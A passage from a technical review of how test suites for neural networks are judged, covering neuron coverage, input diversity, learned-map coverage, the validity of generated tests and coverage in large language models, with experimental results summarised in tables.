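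Surprise coverage, which measures distance from the training data instead of counting neurons or their levels, looks far more promising. But the results depended heavily on the upper limit set for surprise. Chen and colleagues first set the limit at the highest value in the data. When they lowered it enough to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for one photograph classifier fell from 0.68 to −0.86. This is probably because the adversarial examples were the most surprising inputs. Many of them no longer counted under the lower limit, so a suite with more of them had fewer inputs left to fill the buckets.

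To examine ordinary use, without any attack, Chen and colleagues also built suites of only natural inputs and compared coverage with the share of wrong answers. Of 61 correlations, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. Surprise coverage also lost its advantage, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.12.

They attribute this to the small number of natural mistakes, which leaves the suites nearly alike. That explanation is reasonable for a digit classifier that gets 98.68% of its images right, but less convincing for the large photograph classifier, which gets only 64.73% right and so makes about 350 mistakes on a suite of 1,000 images. Random suites would still differ by only a few percentage points, but with 500 suites even a modest relationship should be visible. The correlation with neuron coverage was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of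 the variation in rank.

Other researchers have reported similar results. According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Li, Ma and colleagues found no correlation in 2019 between a natural test set's coverage and its number of misclassified inputs. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan et al. (2023) note that several studies found a positive correlation when the suites included adversarial examples but no significant correlation for natural inputs. They propose judging tests by the variety of their inputs rather than by their coverage.

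All these experiments relied on knowing the correct outputs. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) point out that testers often have no such oracle, so the earlier results may not apply to them. Their study instead used metamorphic testing, which checks only whether outputs are consistent with one another. In a correlation analysis, some coverage measures were useful indicators of how comprehensive a test set was, but the same measures were not robust enough in a second analysis of whether they stayed invariable. This is among the more favourable recent results for neuron coverage, but the measures still work only some of the time, and testers can't tell when without further experiments.

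### Raising coverage on purpose

Even if a measure predicts little in randomly assembled test suites, it could still be a useful target when building suites. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea, with 2,095 test suites and over 200,000 images. They used four digit classifiers, two classifiers of small colour photographs and two driving networks.

Each suite began as 100 images, with every class equally represented. Harel-Canada and colleagues then altered the images with one of two standard attacks. One, known as PGD, looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit on how far any pixel can move. The other, the Carlini–Wagner attack, tries to cause a mistake with as small a change as possible. To raise coverage at the same time, they added a term to what each attack optimises. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the search minimises

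c × (a score that falls as the answer becomes more wrong) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of the activations in the chosen layers),

where c and λ are weights. Evening out a layer tends to lift more neurons over the threshold. For example, outputs of 10, 1, 1 and 0 scale to 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so one neuron in four exceeds a threshold of 0.2. Outputs of 5, 3, 3 and 1 scale to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so three do.

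A fault was a wrong answer on an altered image. Because the driving networks output a steering angle, Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the angles into 25 bands of 2 degrees and treated each band as a class. They also judged the suites by how natural the images looked and how evenly the networks' answers were spread over the classes. For naturalness, they used two automatic scores common in research on image generation, and left out the digits because those scores suit photographs. They measured the spread of answers with a formula from ecology:

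evenness = −(sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ) ÷ ln(number of classes),

where pᵢ is the share of answers in class i. With ten classes, an equal split scores 1. If half the answers are "bird" and the rest are spread equally over the other nine classes, the score is 0.78, and if every answer is "bird", it is 0.

Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 64 correlations with coverage for each of these qualities. For faults, the 64 come from eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. They expected strong positive correlations, of at least 0.7, and found very few:

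| Quality of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of answers | 3 | 21 |

The two columns use different standards. For faults, only one of the 33 negative correlations was strong (−0.83), and some were close to zero. The photograph classifier ResNet56 had moderate positive correlations, between 0.52 and 0.59, in five of its eight results. So the table is good evidence that higher coverage doesn't dependably go with more faults, but much weaker evidence that it generally goes with fewer. The unpredictability of the correlation may matter more to testers. At a threshold of 0.2 and with the same attack, the correlation was −0.23 for a five-layer digit classifier and 0.76 for a ten-layer one of the same type.

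The clearest sign of harm is in the attack's average success rate, which fell steadily as λ gave more weight to even activations:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

### Why pushing coverage up can backfire

Part of the fall in success comes from giving the search a second goal. The search can change each image only so much, and a change that evens out activations is usually not the one that best causes a mistake. An irrelevant second goal, such as making the picture greener, would probably also have lowered the success rate. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not test one, so their experiment shows that pursuing coverage this way finds fewer faults, but not that the extra coverage itself is the cause.

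The loss of naturalness probably has more to do with coverage. A trained network responds unevenly to a real image, with some neurons strongly active and many nearly silent. An image that activates a whole layer about equally is therefore likely to look unlike anything in the network's training data. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that some classes had higher coverage to begin with. Raising coverage pushed images towards those classes, so the wrong answers were concentrated in them.

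Evening out activations also doesn't reliably raise coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by an average of 17% of its starting value, but at 0.75 it fell on average in both driving networks. A different method of raising coverage could have given different results.

Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, tried a different reward, which was higher when each neuron's outputs were spread more evenly over its range across a batch of images. Without this reward, the PGD attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to between 7% and 24% on three sets of images. With the reward heavily weighted, accuracy stayed between 79% and 90%, so the search again found far fewer mistakes when it also had to raise coverage.

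### Searches without gradients

Both experiments started from attacks that calculate exactly how each pixel affects the answer. Most coverage-guided tools instead change an input more or less at random, by rotating or blurring it for example, and keep the result if coverage rises. Yuan and colleagues tested this approach with 1,000 starting images and a limit of 10,000 rounds or six hours. For two versions of the same network design, one trained on small photographs and one on larger ones, the results were:

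| What guided the search | Small photographs: mistakes / images kept | Larger photographs: mistakes / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

Neuron coverage found fewer mistakes than random changes, but a higher share of the images it kept were mistakes: 59% against 47% for small photographs, and 80% against 64% for larger ones. Someone who has to check every result by hand might prefer the higher share. The mistakes were also spread more evenly over the classes than those from random changes, unlike in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, because the random search kept every image, while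 the guided searches rejected images that had changed too much.

NLC, Yuan and colleagues' own measure of how neurons vary together, had the best results in the table. It found the most mistakes and did best on both scores of naturalness, which is evidence that internal activity can guide a search well. But NLC doesn't count covered neurons and has no level that counts as 100%, so its success doesn't justify a target such as 90% neuron coverage.

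Yan, Tao and colleagues, in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), compared coverage-guided searches with gradient-based attacks, which search directly for inputs the network gets wrong. The attacks found more defects, and training on the inputs they produced made networks more robust. Yang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), repeated the study and extended it to a larger network and higher-resolution images. They confirmed that coverage-guided methods were less effective.

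That is a demanding comparison, since a gradient-based attack uses the correct answer to guide its search and a coverage-guided search does not. Supporters of coverage could also say that they want a wider range of mistakes, not the largest number of similar ones. The replication gives them some support, because training on the attacks' results did not repair the mistakes that coverage-guided searches had found. Yan and colleagues thought this was because the coverage-guided tools could also make changes that gradients cannot follow. Yang and colleagues restricted the tools to changes that gradients can follow, and training on the attacks' results still did not repair the mistakes.

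So the two kinds of search seem to find different mistakes. But to attribute the difference to coverage, one would also need to show that random changes don't find the same mistakes.

### Coverage and robustness across networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether networks with higher coverage are harder to fool. They trained 25 networks on digits or small photographs, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 networks. Training, attacking and measuring the networks took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

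They estimated robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an input must be before the answer can change, so a higher score is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can move when its input changes slightly, so a lower one is better. Dong and colleagues then gave the same standard test set to every network trained on the same data and compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is

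τ = (share of network pairs that both measures rank the same way) − (share they rank in opposite ways).

For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. This means that in a random pair of the networks, the one with higher coverage is less robust about 58% to 65% of the time. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Among the other measures, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with the CLEVER score, and only weakly, for the photograph networks.

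This is good evidence against judging a network's robustness by its coverage. But it is weak evidence about whether one test suite is better than another for the same network, because every network got the same tests. Coverage also depends on a network's design, as it did with the copied neurons in the alarm example. Dong and colleagues compared 14 designs and found that some correlations changed direction between families of networks. Even a useful measure of test suites could fail to rank such different networks correctly.

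### Retraining on the inputs found

Finding a mistake helps developers only if they can act on it. They can usually correct the faulty code in ordinary software, but with a neural network they normally add the input that exposed the mistake to the training data and train again, which changes many weights at once and may produce a rather different network.

Dong and colleagues compared how much the attacked images raised a network's coverage with how much retraining improved its robustness. No coverage measure correlated with the improvement, except that top-k coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score for the photograph networks. For those networks, how well the retrained network preserved the original's correct answers was a better sign of improvement.

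Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a more direct test on a practical task, finding people in pictures of crowds. Their detector, YOLOv3, learned from 10,000 images, and they altered others to look for failures. An altered image counted as a failure if the detector's precision fell to 60% or less of its value for the original, or to 30% or less under a stricter rule. In some runs, the altered image also had to raise coverage. They then retrained the detector on the failures and measured the improvement relative to the original detector:

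| Failures came from | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes, such as brightness | clean images | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Ordinary changes | adversarial images | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Adversarial changes | clean images | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Adversarial changes | adversarial images | 63.50% | 67.19% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage condition did not. Each figure in the last column is the average of only two retrained detectors, which is too few to show that the condition did harm. In the second row, those two improved by 58.34% and 68.58%, a gap three times the difference between the columns.

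Piat and colleagues rewarded neuron coverage during training, on the theory that attackers can exploit neurons that stay inactive in training. Against PGD attacks on small photographs, accuracy was 13% after ordinary training, 28% with the coverage reward, and 71% after training on PGD attacks. Combining the reward with training on attacks gave only 34%, and no weighting of the two did better than training on attacks alone.

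### A similar dispute over code coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a lack of correlation but do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn mainly against making it the objective when generating tests. They also compare their finding with a well-known one about ordinary software.

Inozemtseva and Holmes published that finding in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many small planted faults each suite detected. Suites with higher code coverage detected more faults, but much of the difference arose because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was low to moderate. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target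 for quality.

Critics have questioned whether experiments should hold suite size constant. Programmers normally raise coverage by adding tests, so an experiment that fixes the number of tests removes part of the benefit of raising coverage. Holmes himself later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), which argued that size is not a confounding variable and that sorting suites by size is unrealistic. On this view, a fairer experiment lets testers follow each method as they would in practice and then accounts for the effort involved.

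This objection also applies to Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it is a weaker defence of neuron coverage than of code coverage. A programmer who sees an unexecuted branch can write a test for it, whereas a tester can raise low neuron coverage by adding almost any images, including noisy copies of old ones. The easiest way to raise the score may therefore reveal no faults. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that even a coverage measure that correlated with accuracy or robustness would not necessarily provide better safety guarantees.

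Inozemtseva and Holmes defend using coverage to find what the tests have missed, but this use remains largely untested for neurons. The experiments described here either compare coverage scores or try to raise them. Another experiment could give some testers a list of inactive neurons, let them work out which inputs activate each one, and compare the number of mistakes they find with the number found by testers who spend the same time without the list.

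## Judging tests by their inputs: realism, diversity and learned features

A network's failure on a test matters for ordinary use only if a similar input could occur there. Tools that raise neuron coverage don't ensure this. DeepTest adds effects such as blur, fog and rain to road photographs. DLFuzz, which needs only one network, adds faint noise chosen to raise neuron coverage and cause a wrong answer. Both assume that the change doesn't alter the right answer, and neither they nor DeepXplore checks whether the resulting image looks like one a camera would record.

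Mengshi Zhang and colleagues objected in *DeepRoad* (2018) that many such images of driving scenes were unrealistic. They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network generates images, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training each against the other improves both. Trained on real footage of different weather, it could turn an image of a sunny road into a snowy or rainy one. A driving network should steer in roughly the same way in both versions, but DeepRoad found thousands of cases in three driving networks where it did not.

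Generated images imitate weather better than painted-on rain does, but a convincing image can still be a bad test because the generator may move the edge of the road, which would make the original steering angle wrong.

### How many generated tests are valid?

Ordinary programs can reject meaningless inputs. A square-root function can raise an error for a negative number, but an animal classifier will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore calls an input *valid* if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the labels the network is meant to use. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered picture of a dog can look absurd and still be recognisable as a dog.

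Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, automated the check with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. It usually rebuilds images poorly if they are unlike the training data. Dola and colleagues chose the cut-off for a poor rebuild that best separated the kind of image the tested network was trained on from an unrelated kind, such as digits from clothes. For digits, this cut-off misjudged fewer than 2% of either kind.

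They applied it to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, for eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid, but the figure varied widely. For digits, more than 90% of DeepXplore's tests with a covered patch were invalid, compared with fewer than 1% of those with small blackouts. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid.

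Invalid tests also count toward coverage. For the smallest digit classifier, DeepXplore's valid tests covered 38.5% of the neurons and its invalid tests 55.8%. Across all the networks, four coverage measures and every tool except DeepConcolic, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in just under 60% of comparisons. Including DeepConcolic, which accounts for a third of all comparisons, raises the share to 72%, but it had no valid tests to compare with. The groups also differed in size, which affects coverage. The results still show that a tester can raise coverage with images the checker would reject.

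The number of images rejected depends on the checker. Dola and colleagues also tried PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, in place of the autoencoder. PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's digit tests, whereas the autoencoder had rejected fewer than 1% of them for one of the digit classifiers.

### What people see in the tests

Riccio and Tonella asked people instead. They ran five tools and had 220 crowdworkers label the results, two per image. Every digit test started from a 5 and every photograph test from a pizza. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that people considered valid, and the second is the percentage of those that still showed the original class:

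| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

Only DeepXplore and DLFuzz aim to increase neuron coverage. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make new images with a generative model, and DeepJanus bends the lines of a digit drawn as a vector graphic.

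People accepted all of DLFuzz's digits, while an autoencoder of the kind Dola and colleagues had used accepted 37%. Much of the disagreement came from faint noise in the background, which is always pure black in the training images. So the 42% is better read as the share of tests unlike the training data than as the share that make no sense. The automatic checkers also made the opposite mistake, accepting all the photographs even though people rejected 40% of Sinvad's as showing no real object.

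The second figure in each pair is more troubling because it concerns the oracle. Sinvad's house numbers looked fine to people, but only 9% still showed a 5, so only about one in twelve of the "mistakes" it reported was a recognisable house number that the network had got wrong. These percentages probably make the tools look slightly better than they are, since Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two people disagreed, including between a quarter and a third of the house numbers.

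Nearly every failure DLFuzz reported on digits was a genuine mistake on a readable image. This is good evidence against the claim that coverage-guided tools produce only nonsense, but it doesn't show that the failures are likely in use. Riccio and Tonella conclude that tools of this kind suit security testing better than functional testing. Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding that pursuing neuron coverage tends to make images less natural suggests the same.

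Byun and colleagues treat confusing a mule with a donkey as a different kind of failure from confusing a donkey with a cat because someone has altered the picture. A network's resistance to everyday disturbances, such as a change in brightness, is its average performance over those disturbances, weighted by how often each one occurs. A search that keeps any input that activates a new neuron has no information about those frequencies.

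One remedy is to make realism part of the search. Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that each step also had to keep the image close to the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, with neuron coverage at least as high. They measured validity with the same autoencoder that guided the search, so people might judge the images differently.

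### Scoring a suite by how much its images differ

Testers could also stop looking at neurons and judge the images themselves. Aghababaeyan et al., who proposed this, run each image through VGG-16, a classifier trained on a large collection of photographs, and take 512 numbers from late in that network as the image's *features*. The network under test plays no part. If V is a table with one row of features per image, the suite's *geometric diversity* is

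G = det(V × Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is the table turned on its side and det is the determinant. For two images with two features each, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), this works out as

G = (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)²,

which is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two rows span:

| Image A | Image B | G |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | (1, 1) | 0 |

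Unrelated images score high and near-copies score low. The last row shows a drawback, which is that two images with the same features in the same proportions score 0 even though one shows them five times as strongly.

Like the determinant that Kim and colleagues suggested for activations, the geometric diversity score can fall when testers add tests. For example, with three features, the images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) score 1, and adding (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) lowers the score to 0.01. The score is also 0 whenever the suite has more images than features, and it isn't a fraction of any total. Testers can therefore use it to rank suites of the same size, but not to decide when to stop testing.

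The diversity score responds to variety that people would recognise. Aghababaeyan et al. built sets of 100 images from one class, then two, and so on up to ten, and the score rose at every step. A rival measure, based on how far each set can be compressed, failed this check and took about an hour per set.

### Counting faults instead of mistakes

To avoid counting many mistakes with the same cause, Aghababaeyan et al. estimated the number of distinct causes as follows:

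1. Collect every image, from the training and test data, that the network gets wrong.
2. Describe each by its VGG-16 features, its correct class and the class the network gave it.
3. Compress these descriptions and let a program find dense clusters of similar mistakes.
4. Count each cluster as one fault and discard the mistakes that fit no cluster.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check the clusters, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a cluster and tested them on the remaining 15%. Averaged over each network's ten largest clusters, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the held-out images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. This is decent evidence that the mistakes in a cluster share a cause, at least in the large clusters. Discarding isolated mistakes is harder to justify for a measure of diversity, since a diverse suite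 should catch one-off failures too.

They then drew random suites of natural images, 60 at each of five sizes, for six combinations of network and data. In each of these 30 settings, they calculated the rank correlation between a suite's score and the number of faults it revealed:

| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
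| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The correlations were modest. For four of the six combinations, they lay between 0.25 and 0.39 and averaged 0.31, so diversity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in rank. They also varied less than expected. With 60 suites per setting, chance alone should make such correlations vary by about 0.12, and around a third of the settings should have missed significance. The reported values vary by less than 0.04, so an independent replication would be very useful.

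The comparison may also be circular, because VGG-16's features define both the diversity score and the faults. A suite spread widely over those features is more likely to land in many clusters of them. Aghababaeyan et al. looked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, right and wrong, and found no positive correlation between the number of these clusters in a suite and the number of faults it revealed. That is somewhat reassuring, but the score and the faults still depend on the same features. In preliminary experiments that counted wrong answers instead of faults, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count.

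The networks were also weak by current standards. The two digit classifiers labeled 84.5% and 87.85% of their images correctly, while the same designs usually exceed 98%. A better network makes fewer and stranger mistakes, which may not form neat clusters.

The comparison is still evidence against neuron coverage. Only 13 of 175 correlations between input diversity and coverage measures were positive and significant, although supporters of neuron coverage had expected diverse inputs to activate more neurons.

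### Coverage of a learned map

Byun and colleagues wanted a black-box measure that, unlike geometric diversity, would give a percentage. They use a variational autoencoder as a map: the encoder gives each image a position in a space with d dimensions. They divide each dimension into k ranges that hold equal shares of the training data, which cuts the map into kᵈ cells. Then

manifold combination coverage = (cells that contain at least one test) ÷ kᵈ.

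A *manifold* is such a low-dimensional surface inside a much larger space. In a small illustration with two dimensions, each divided into ten ranges, 45 images of digits covered 34 of the 100 cells. The images deliberately included no 2s or 6s. Running the decoder on some of the empty cells produced 2s and 6s, and a cell near the covered 0s produced a 0 in an unfamiliar style. The tester can therefore see what is missing, whereas a tester who finds an inactive neuron has to work out what would activate it.

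The picture helps because the dimensions have no names. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), in which Byun and Rayadurgam first proposed the idea, acknowledges that nobody controls which human-understandable feature a dimension represents. One dimension might represent the thickness of the pen stroke, and another might represent a blend of slant and size.

Larger maps need more tests to fill. The experiments used seven dimensions with five or six ranges each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A suite of 10,000 images can cover at most 12.8% of the smaller map and 3.6% of the larger one. Some cells may also be impossible to reach.

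To compare criteria, Byun and colleagues went through a large pool of images in random order and kept each one that raised the coverage in question. They did this for nine networks. For digits and small photographs, the map did no better than random selection at picking out failures, and neither did the measures that count neurons or their levels. For driving images the map did much better, perhaps because they came from different circumstances than the training data:

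| Driving network | Random | Finer map | Neuron boundary coverage | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 16% | 47% | 20% | 66% |
| Network-in-Network | 17% | 65% | 35% | 78% |
| ResNet | 17% | 40% | 16% | 56% |

The figures are the share of selected images that the network got wrong. The method in the last column doesn't use coverage. It selects the images whose answers the network is most uncertain about. This beat every coverage criterion at finding failures, and combining it with a criterion generally made it worse. But it can only select from images that testers already have, and it doesn't show whether a test suite is good enough.

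On the driving data, suites chosen with the map were also better balanced than random suites, with a spread of steering angles closer to that of the training data. For retraining, the map was slightly worse on average than the white-box measures. Byun and colleagues conclude more broadly that no criterion was consistently effective.

### Counting combinations of features

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, also measure coverage on an autoencoder's map, but they first filter out images that look unlike the training data, so invalid tests add no coverage. They can then count combinations of a few dimensions at a time instead of whole cells, as in the nine driving tests that covered every pair of values. A map with seven dimensions of five ranges each has 78,125 full combinations but only 21 × 25 = 525 pairs of values, and each test covers 21 of those pairs.

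Their illustration uses simple shapes drawn in frames of 64 by 64 pixels, so each image contains 4,096 numbers. An autoencoder with six dimensions learned to use five of them for horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth encoded nothing, so the method ignores it. This is as close as any of these measures comes to a tester's own list of factors, and nobody had to write the list. But the dataset's makers had built it from exactly those five features. Photographs of streets have no such known set of features, and Dola and colleagues point out that no method can yet reliably count or identify the features in a learned map.

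They report that coverage rises with the number of fault-revealing tests in a suite and is more sensitive than white-box measures to differences between suites. A later tool, described by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, works in the opposite direction by choosing combinations on the map and having a generative model draw them. It can also target the thinly populated edges. Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that the tool's tests reach 100% on this measure. Here, too, someone must check that each drawing shows what it should, as Sinvad's house numbers demonstrate.

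The filter may exclude realistic inputs. For example, an autoencoder trained on dry roads may rate a flooded street as unfamiliar as random noise, so a test of it would not count. The filter is easiest to defend if the finished system also uses it to reject unfamiliar inputs, as Dola and colleagues outlined in 2021. Developers then need to test the filter on inputs from outside the training data, and a moving car needs a safe fallback for when the filter rejects an input.

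### Does it matter whether the measure is black-box?

In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) evaluated black-box and white-box measures in the same way, on seven networks and six sets of images. For each network, they used its training data to learn how a measure's score relates to the share of faults a test set reveals, then used that relationship to predict the share for new, unlabelled test sets. The predictions apply only to test sets that resemble the training data.

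They compared feature-combination coverage, both versions of surprise coverage, and a *mutation score*. To get a mutation score, testers make many slightly damaged copies of the network. A suite exposes a copy if at least one input that the original gets right is one that the copy gets wrong, and

mutation score = (damaged copies exposed) ÷ (all damaged copies).

| Measure | Access needed | Typical error in the predicted share of faults |
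|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | white-box | 9 percentage points |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | white-box | 17 |
| Feature-combination coverage | black-box | 18 |

The density version of surprise coverage did not predict accurately. Looking inside the network made almost no difference between the two coverage measures in the table, but the most accurate measure overall was white-box. So a network's internals can contain useful information, despite Aghababaeyan et al.'s results. The distance version of surprise coverage had no significant correlation in any of their 30 settings, yet it predicted fairly well here. Differences in suite size may explain part of this discrepancy.

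The relationship between score and faults also varied widely between networks and was usually far from linear. A feature-combination coverage of 60% could therefore indicate a thorough suite for one network and a poor one for another. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can be used directly as a measure of the ability to find faults. Even the mutation score depends on how it is defined. In their example, four digit images expose both damaged copies of a network, which gives a score of 100%, but an alternative definition that counts each digit class separately gives 25%.

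### How close this comes to usage coverage

The list of things to cover doesn't change when developers retrain the network under test, an advantage these measures share with usage coverage and the main one it has over neuron coverage. Testers also don't have to write down scenarios. But what counts as different now depends on another network and its training data, and that network may distinguish inputs by the wrong features.

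A car's camera might photograph an empty street in sunshine, the same street in snow, and the sunny street with a child stepping off the kerb. In most feature spaces, the first two photographs are probably far apart, because nearly every pixel differs, while the first and third are close together. A test suite chosen for diversity would then include the snow photograph and might omit the one with the child, even though a person writing test scenarios would list the child first. Features trained to recognise pedestrians would help, but someone would have to decide that pedestrians matter.

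Diversity also doesn't measure how often a situation occurs or how much harm a mistake in it would do. A suite chosen to be as varied as possible contains a larger share of unusual situations than real use does, so a network's accuracy on it can't be used to estimate its accuracy in real use. Dividing the map into ranges with equal shares of the training data doesn't solve this, because the training data may have different proportions from real use, and because a cell counts once whether it holds a thousand everyday scenes or one rare one.

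The two approaches can fill some of each other's gaps. An empty cell on a learned map can point a tester to a situation that nobody had listed, and the decoder can produce a picture of it. The tester can then judge whether the situation could happen on the road, how often, and who would get hurt.

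## Large language models: open-ended use and very large networks

A general-purpose chatbot has neither the declared domain of a driving system nor the fixed set of answers of an image classifier. People can ask it for anything they can put into words, so nobody can list its uses in advance. The network behind it, a *large language model*, reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Testers with access to the network can still list its neurons, but first they have to decide what counts as a neuron and when it is active.

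### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an *attention* part and a *feed-forward* part. In the attention part, several "heads" combine information from different tokens, and another layer mixes the results. In the feed-forward part, two layers process each token separately.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, counted four sets of numbers in each block as neurons: the heads' outputs, the same outputs after mixing, and the outputs of the two feed-forward layers. They left out the numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the others, which they considered intermediate steps, but suggested that future measures include them because doing so may reveal more about errors.

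Each neuron produces one number per token, so it has 20 activations for a sentence of 20 tokens. Ren and colleagues averaged these activations, which can hide a brief response, just as averaging a filter's outputs can in an image network. If a neuron outputs 0.9 for one token and 0 for the other 19, its average is 0.045, far below a threshold of 0.25.

*LeCov* (2024) criticizes older criteria for ignoring how activations change as a model generates text. It proposes measures for single steps and one that requires a neuron to activate more than a chosen number of times. But if one activation at any step is enough to cover a neuron, long conversations raise coverage quickly. A neuron with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the threshold at each token has a 99% chance of passing it at least once in 5,000 tokens. Requiring more activations slows this down, but testers then have to choose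 how many to require.

### Ordinary text already covers most neurons

Ren and colleagues report detailed results for three models. BERT, which classifies text, has 110 million parameters (weights and constants). T5 has 220 million, and Llama 2, which writes text one token at a time as chatbots do, has 7 billion. The tasks included sorting news stories, judging whether a review is positive, translating and summarising.

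For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 ordinary texts that the model classified correctly. Plain neuron coverage was already high:

| Threshold | BERT | T5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |

At a threshold of 0.25, no further test could raise BERT's score, whatever mistakes it revealed.

They then made two altered versions of the 5,000 texts, both with small changes to letters or words. The model still answered correctly on one version but answered wrongly on the other. They added each version separately to the originals and compared how much coverage rose. Both enlarged suites contain 10,000 texts, so size cannot explain a difference in coverage.

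The table gives the rise in percentage points for harmless changes, then for error-causing ones. Encoder-only models such as BERT read text, decoder-only models such as Llama 2 write it, and T5 combines the two designs.

| Measure | Encoder-only | Decoder-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
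| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 19.3 / 19.8 | 21.6 / 22.1 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 19.4 / 20.1 | 21.8 / 22.6 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Causality-aware coverage is a newer measure that estimates the share of connections between neurons whose effect the tests reveal. Ren and colleagues also tested NLC, which measures how neurons vary together, and the version of it that updates only when the score rises. Counting different settings separately, there are 11 measures for each of three designs.

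Averaged over all 33 combinations, harmless changes raised coverage scores by 4.6 points and error-causing changes raised them by 4.8. The difference calculated from the paper's table is 0.23 points, though the paper gives 0.28 in one place and 0.32 in others. By any of these figures, nearly all of the extra coverage came from the new inputs rather than the errors.

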